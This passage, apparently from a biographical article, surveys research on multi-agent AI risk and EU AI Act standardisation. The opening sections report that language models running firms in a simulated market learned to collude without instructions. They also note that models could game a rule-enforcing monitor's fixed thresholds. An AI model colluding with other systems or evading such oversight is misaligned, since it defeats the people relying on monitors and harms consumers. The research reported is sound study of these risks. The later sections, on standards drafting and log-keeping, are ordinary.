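Collusion between AI systems, one of the subjects missing from the benchmarks, became a focus of the lab's later work. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argued that models that are safe individually can still fail as a group. They called the point at which this happens the Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon. Where it lies depends on who communicates with whom, how hard the models' reasoning is to follow, and how far their goals drift apart.

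They sorted the risks by scale. In a group of two to five models, one may treat an instruction in another's output as authoritative and pass it on. Among dozens or hundreds, similar models may settle too early on the same wrong answer. At the level of the whole system, models may collude or split into hostile groups. The paper treats safety as a property of the whole system, much as Bisconti's thesis treated sociality. It describes the largest failures as "autopoietic", Maturana and Varela's word for self-maintaining systems.

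Bisconti and colleagues define an emergent risk as one that tests of a single model cannot reveal, but their taxonomy includes sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which a single chatbot can easily show. They presented the taxonomy as preliminary and had not yet tested it.

Their proposed remedy was "Institutional AI", in which a group of models would govern itself by proposing rules, judging one another's compliance and revising the rules when necessary. The design had changed considerably by January 2026, when the lab published two papers with *Institutional AI* in their titles. In the more theoretical one, *Institutional AI* (2026), Pierucci, Bisconti and colleagues moved the rules outside the models, into a public "governance graph". The graph sets out the states an agent can be in, such as good standing or suspension, and what moves it between them. A component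 called the Oracle looks for violations, and another, the Controller, applies the consequences. Regulators could inspect the rules without seeing a company's code.

The new design relies on enforcement where the old one relied on the models' cooperation. This may owe something to Pierucci, who had earlier co-written a simulation of Thomas Hobbes's social contract, according to his biography at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies. Hobbes thought that agreements were worthless without a power to enforce them. The change also reduces the danger, noted in the December paper, that models supervising other models might collude with them, but the rules no longer adapt by themselves.

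*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested the design in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as output rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. In an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, models in such a market had learned to divide it, each taking one product, although they could not talk to each other and nobody had told them to collude.

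The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the models had no rules against collusion. In another, their prompts contained a written ban. In the third, the Oracle checked production figures for signs of market division, using fixed thresholds and no language model, and the Controller could issue warnings, fines or suspensions. Fines began at 35% of a round's profit and could rise to 100%. The researchers reasoned that a selfish firm will stop colluding if the chance of being caught times the expected penalty is at least as large as the extra profit from collusion.

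The team tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against one another, in six pairings, with 90 runs per condition. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing the firms' specialisation and market shares with those expected if each firm made its best response to the other's output. The average was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with enforcement. Severe collusion occurred in 50%, 44.4% and 5.6% of runs respectively.

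Enforcement reduced the average in all six pairings. The written ban lowered the average from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

This is good evidence that the whole enforcement package worked better than the ban in this market. It is weaker evidence that the fines were responsible, because the governed models also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover it. A fourth condition with notices but no penalties would have helped separate the two effects. The threat of punishment was seldom enough by itself, since the Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

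The Oracle also monitored specialisation and market concentration, the same two measures the researchers used to grade collusion, so a model could learn to keep both figures low while still restricting output to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognised that models might game fixed thresholds, and proposed further tests with more firms and open communication between them. Using consumer prices as a main outcome would show more directly whether buyers benefit.

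## Work on standards for the EU AI Act

Bisconti's formula for trustworthiness needed a list of the qualities an AI system should have, which he and his co-authors left to researchers and standards bodies. He also does this kind of work himself, helping to write the AI Trustworthiness Framework in JTC 21's Working Group 4, which deals with the "foundational and societal aspects" of AI.

### His role and his fellowships

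The biography for his March 2026 podcast calls Bisconti a leader of the work on the Framework, which fits "project leader", the title standards bodies give to the person who steers a document through drafting. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page about Part 1 of the series, instead lists him as "chair" without naming the group. He most likely chairs a group working on the Framework, and nothing on the page suggests that he chairs JTC 21 as a whole. The page also lists Patrick Bezombes and Enrico Panai, both under France, as convenors, the usual title for heads of working groups, and names Eva Marečková and Pavel Toman from the Czech Republic. It lists only experts with StandICT grants, so the full drafting team is probably larger.

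Experts normally join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. The main one in Italy, Bisconti's country, is UNI, but his StandICT profile doesn't list a position in an Italian delegation or the date he joined the committee. The German standards body DIN gives 9 April 2024 as the official start of the Framework project in its entry *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

StandICT.eu awards EU-funded grants, called fellowships, to experts who work on standards. The profile *Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi* lists five undated proposals, two of them with the same title and text. In several, Bisconti argues that small companies struggle with standards because they have to collect requirements from many documents, and that the Framework would give them a single entry point. He also expected it to increase people's acceptance of AI, which had been his subject at CyberEthics Lab. Another proposal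 focuses more on notified bodies, the organisations that assess certain products before sale. The Framework would give these bodies common criteria for Articles 12 to 15 of the AI Act and a basis for training auditors, and companies would need less outside consultancy.

One fellowship also supports work on human oversight at ISO and IEC, the global standards organisations. The profile doesn't name a document, but it may be ISO/IEC 42105, a guide to human oversight of AI systems. The guide was under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal.

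### From one document to three parts

The Framework began as a single, broad document. DIN's entry still has the original description, in which the Framework would set high-level requirements for every sector and provide a method for adapting them to particular users and applications. A task group in Working Group 4 wrote a working draft, which national experts received on 12 November 2024 with four weeks to comment. StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) explained that the Framework was meant to direct readers to more detailed standards on subjects such as risk management, data and cybersecurity.

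JTC 21 then divided the document more than once, so sources disagree about what Parts 2 and 3 cover. An earlier sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité put logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1, and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. On 11 March 2026, Serbia's standards body approved a national project for a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). By July, those two topics had separate parts, and Part 1 now covers logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight. The StandICT.eu page for Part 2 gives it the same title and lists Bisconti as chair and Bezombes as convenor.

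These subjects correspond to Articles 12, 13 and 14 of the Act. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, no longer has its own part in the Luxembourg list, although one of Bisconti's proposals covers it. Cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision systems each have a separate draft standard.

Part 1 is the furthest along. It went to public enquiry, when national bodies comment and vote, on 28 May 2026. The standards seller iTeh's catalogue entry for the draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists a due date more than 15 months earlier. Serbia's entry for the enquiry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives 27 July as the closing date. Neither entry gives the result of the vote.

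### Record-keeping under Article 12

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs should help people notice when a system may be becoming dangerous or has changed substantially, and monitor it after sale and during use. The article also sets specific requirements for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

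The European Commission first requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, before the Act was final, and amended the request in June 2025. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that the request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, which include the rules on record-keeping.

Part 1 is JTC 21's response on this point. Its basic requirement is that providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names, must design each system to record events automatically, for almost the same purposes as in Article 12. The draft is more specific than the article about what counts as an event. Examples can include a drop in accuracy, a new sensor reading, a change in security status, or an expected change that doesn't happen.

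The provider then decides how much traceability the system needs. For Article 12, traceability means that the provider or an authority can use the logs to reconstruct how the system was working and to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. To choose the level, the provider checks the characteristics of the hazardous situations it has identified against a table. The first question in the table is whether any of the possible harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep logs long enough to identify the harm and establish its cause.

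For example, a hospital might use a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A patient ranked too low might die, and it could take months for anyone to suspect the ranking, so deleting the logs after a few weeks would breach the draft's requirement. An inspector could use the logs to check whether the hospital had run the right version and used it for its intended purpose.

Part 1 also relies on three other documents, which cover quality management, risk management and the technical side of logging. The logging document is an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a deliberate division in which the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. This avoids duplicating rules, but a small company would need at least four documents to deal with one article, far from the single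 entry point Bisconti had promised.

Annex ZA of Part 1 links the standard's clauses to the Act. If CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard, the Commission will assess it and decide whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Part 1 would give providers the presumption of conformity only after citation. The European Parliament or a member state could still object, and the Commission could then restrict or withdraw the citation.

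### The white paper with Galisai

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain why AI standards are hard to write and why Europe needs them anyway. A standard normally relies on a stable method that gives independent testers consistent results, but many AI systems can produce different outputs from the same input, and developers often update them after sale. Providers may also depend on data that other organisations collected and documented poorly. Benchmarks are an unreliable substitute because a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. In his earlier work on *Bench-2-CoP*, Bisconti had already seen how little some popular benchmarks cover.

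Another difficulty is that AI is usually one component of a larger system. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of software that predicts when equipment will fail. The risk depends on how operators interpret the predictions, whether maintenance schedules change, and whether staff learn to ignore them after false alarms. Bisconti had made a similar argument in his thesis, that a robot's social effects can't be predicted from its design alone. If risk depends on the setting, a general AI standard can't set one acceptable error rate for every sector. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

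They propose dividing the work between two layers of standards. "Horizontal" standards, which apply across sectors, would define the methods, documents and types of test. Sector profiles would then set the thresholds, so each sector would decide what was safe enough. For clinical triage, a profile could require a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent cases that the system catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of non-urgent cases that it correctly leaves out). It could also require the system's confidence estimates to be equally reliable for different demographic groups. A rail profile could use the same basic tests with different thresholds and operating conditions. Laboratories could therefore reuse their tools and expertise across sectors.

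Bisconti and Galisai also redefine reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. Engineers can often make a model repeat its outputs exactly by fixing the random seed, the hardware and the software versions. But these conditions may differ greatly from everyday use, when the load on the system varies and developers change the model. A laboratory would therefore take a baseline measurement under fixed conditions, then vary those conditions in realistic ways and report how much the results changed.

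For example, a triage system that caught between 94% and 95% of urgent cases in every test run would have reproducible sensitivity under this definition, even if the wording of its answers differed each time. This makes more sense than comparing outputs word for word, but the system could miss a different 5% of urgent cases on each run and still have a stable score. For a patient, it matters whether the same symptoms lead to the same ranking. A good profile would therefore need to measure how often individual decisions change, as well as overall performance. Stability also doesn't measure quality, since a system can be consistently bad.

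The plan depends on sector profiles that may take years to write. The Luxembourg list of JTC 21's main projects in July 2026 contains mostly horizontal standards and no profile for triage or rail. Existing rules on medical devices or railway safety may fill part of the gap. Where they don't, a provider could follow every test method and still have no agreed pass mark. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that when thresholds are unknown, standards could require providers to release a system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. Staged release would limit the number of people exposed, but someone would still have to decide when the evidence is good enough for the next stage.

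They are more demanding about the legal annex, arguing that each link between a standard and the Act should be traceable to a particular clause, because a vague link weakens the presumption of conformity and invites litigation. They say that independent consultants appointed by the Commission check these links. For the AI Act, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it would use its own experts. A dozen officials had already reviewed all the drafts in February 2025.

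### Who writes the standards, and how quickly

For her doctoral thesis in Paris, Mélanie Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts about their experience of this work. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), she reported that experts from large companies tend to work in teams because their employers can afford it. Academics and people from civil society often struggle to find the time and money to take part. The Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights also confuses technical specialists, who are under pressure to produce good standards on time. Fellowships like Bisconti's can help with the money, but one funded academic still has less time than a company's team.

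Gornet warned that the Framework might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. In her view, standards bodies avoid difficult value judgements by keeping their texts general. She finished updating her thesis in March 2025, more than a year before Part 1 went to enquiry. The draft partly supports her concern, because its main logging requirement closely follows Article 12. The rule on irreversible harm goes further by giving providers a way to decide how long to keep their logs. But log retention is probably easier to specify than human oversight, where the drafters have to say what a person must understand and be able to do for their supervision to count.

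Gornet proposes refocusing standards on specific uses, so that requirements can depend on the technology and its context. This resembles the sector profiles in the white paper, but Bisconti and Galisai consider a horizontal layer necessary as a shared foundation, while Gornet sees the Act's broad, cross-sector approach as an obstacle to clear requirements. Her criticism will become harder to answer if the profiles are slow to appear.

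In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, also raised unequal participation in a complaint to the European Ombudsman. It claimed that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to make consultants disclose which clients they represented. The complaint was about the system as a whole. Bisconti's StandICT profile lists his roles at both DEXAI and CINI.

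The Commission replied that it monitored the process closely and had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, but had no power to interfere in the technical content. It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. In a letter published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but had not ruled on disclosing agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

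Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve civil society more. She nevertheless suggested that the Commission use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more open. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The outcome supports the campaigners' case for openness, but not their claim that the Commission had failed in its duties.

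Openness also takes time, and CEN and CENELEC had already missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and the extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that passed its enquiry could then skip the formal vote that normally follows.

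CEN and CENELEC argued that the process would stay inclusive because the working groups would still see each draft and the enquiry would stay open to everyone. But the working groups would receive the six drafts only for information and final comments, when major changes are harder to make. When a standard skips the formal vote, the drafters leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. CEN and CENELEC could therefore publish a draft unchanged even after a critic had identified a real fault in it. The announcement doesn't name the six drafts, so it's unclear whether they included any part of the Framework.

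The EU has also given companies more time. In 2026 it amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards were missing. According to European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, the high-risk rules now apply on two dates:

| High-risk AI systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education | 2 December 2027 |
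| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

By October 2026 only the quality management standard had been published, and the others were still in development. iTeh's catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for Part 1, five months after the end-of-2026 target. The Commission would then have about six months to assess and cite the standard before the first of the new deadlines. If it isn't ready in time, providers will still have to keep logs, but they will need to show by other means that their logging complies with Article 12.
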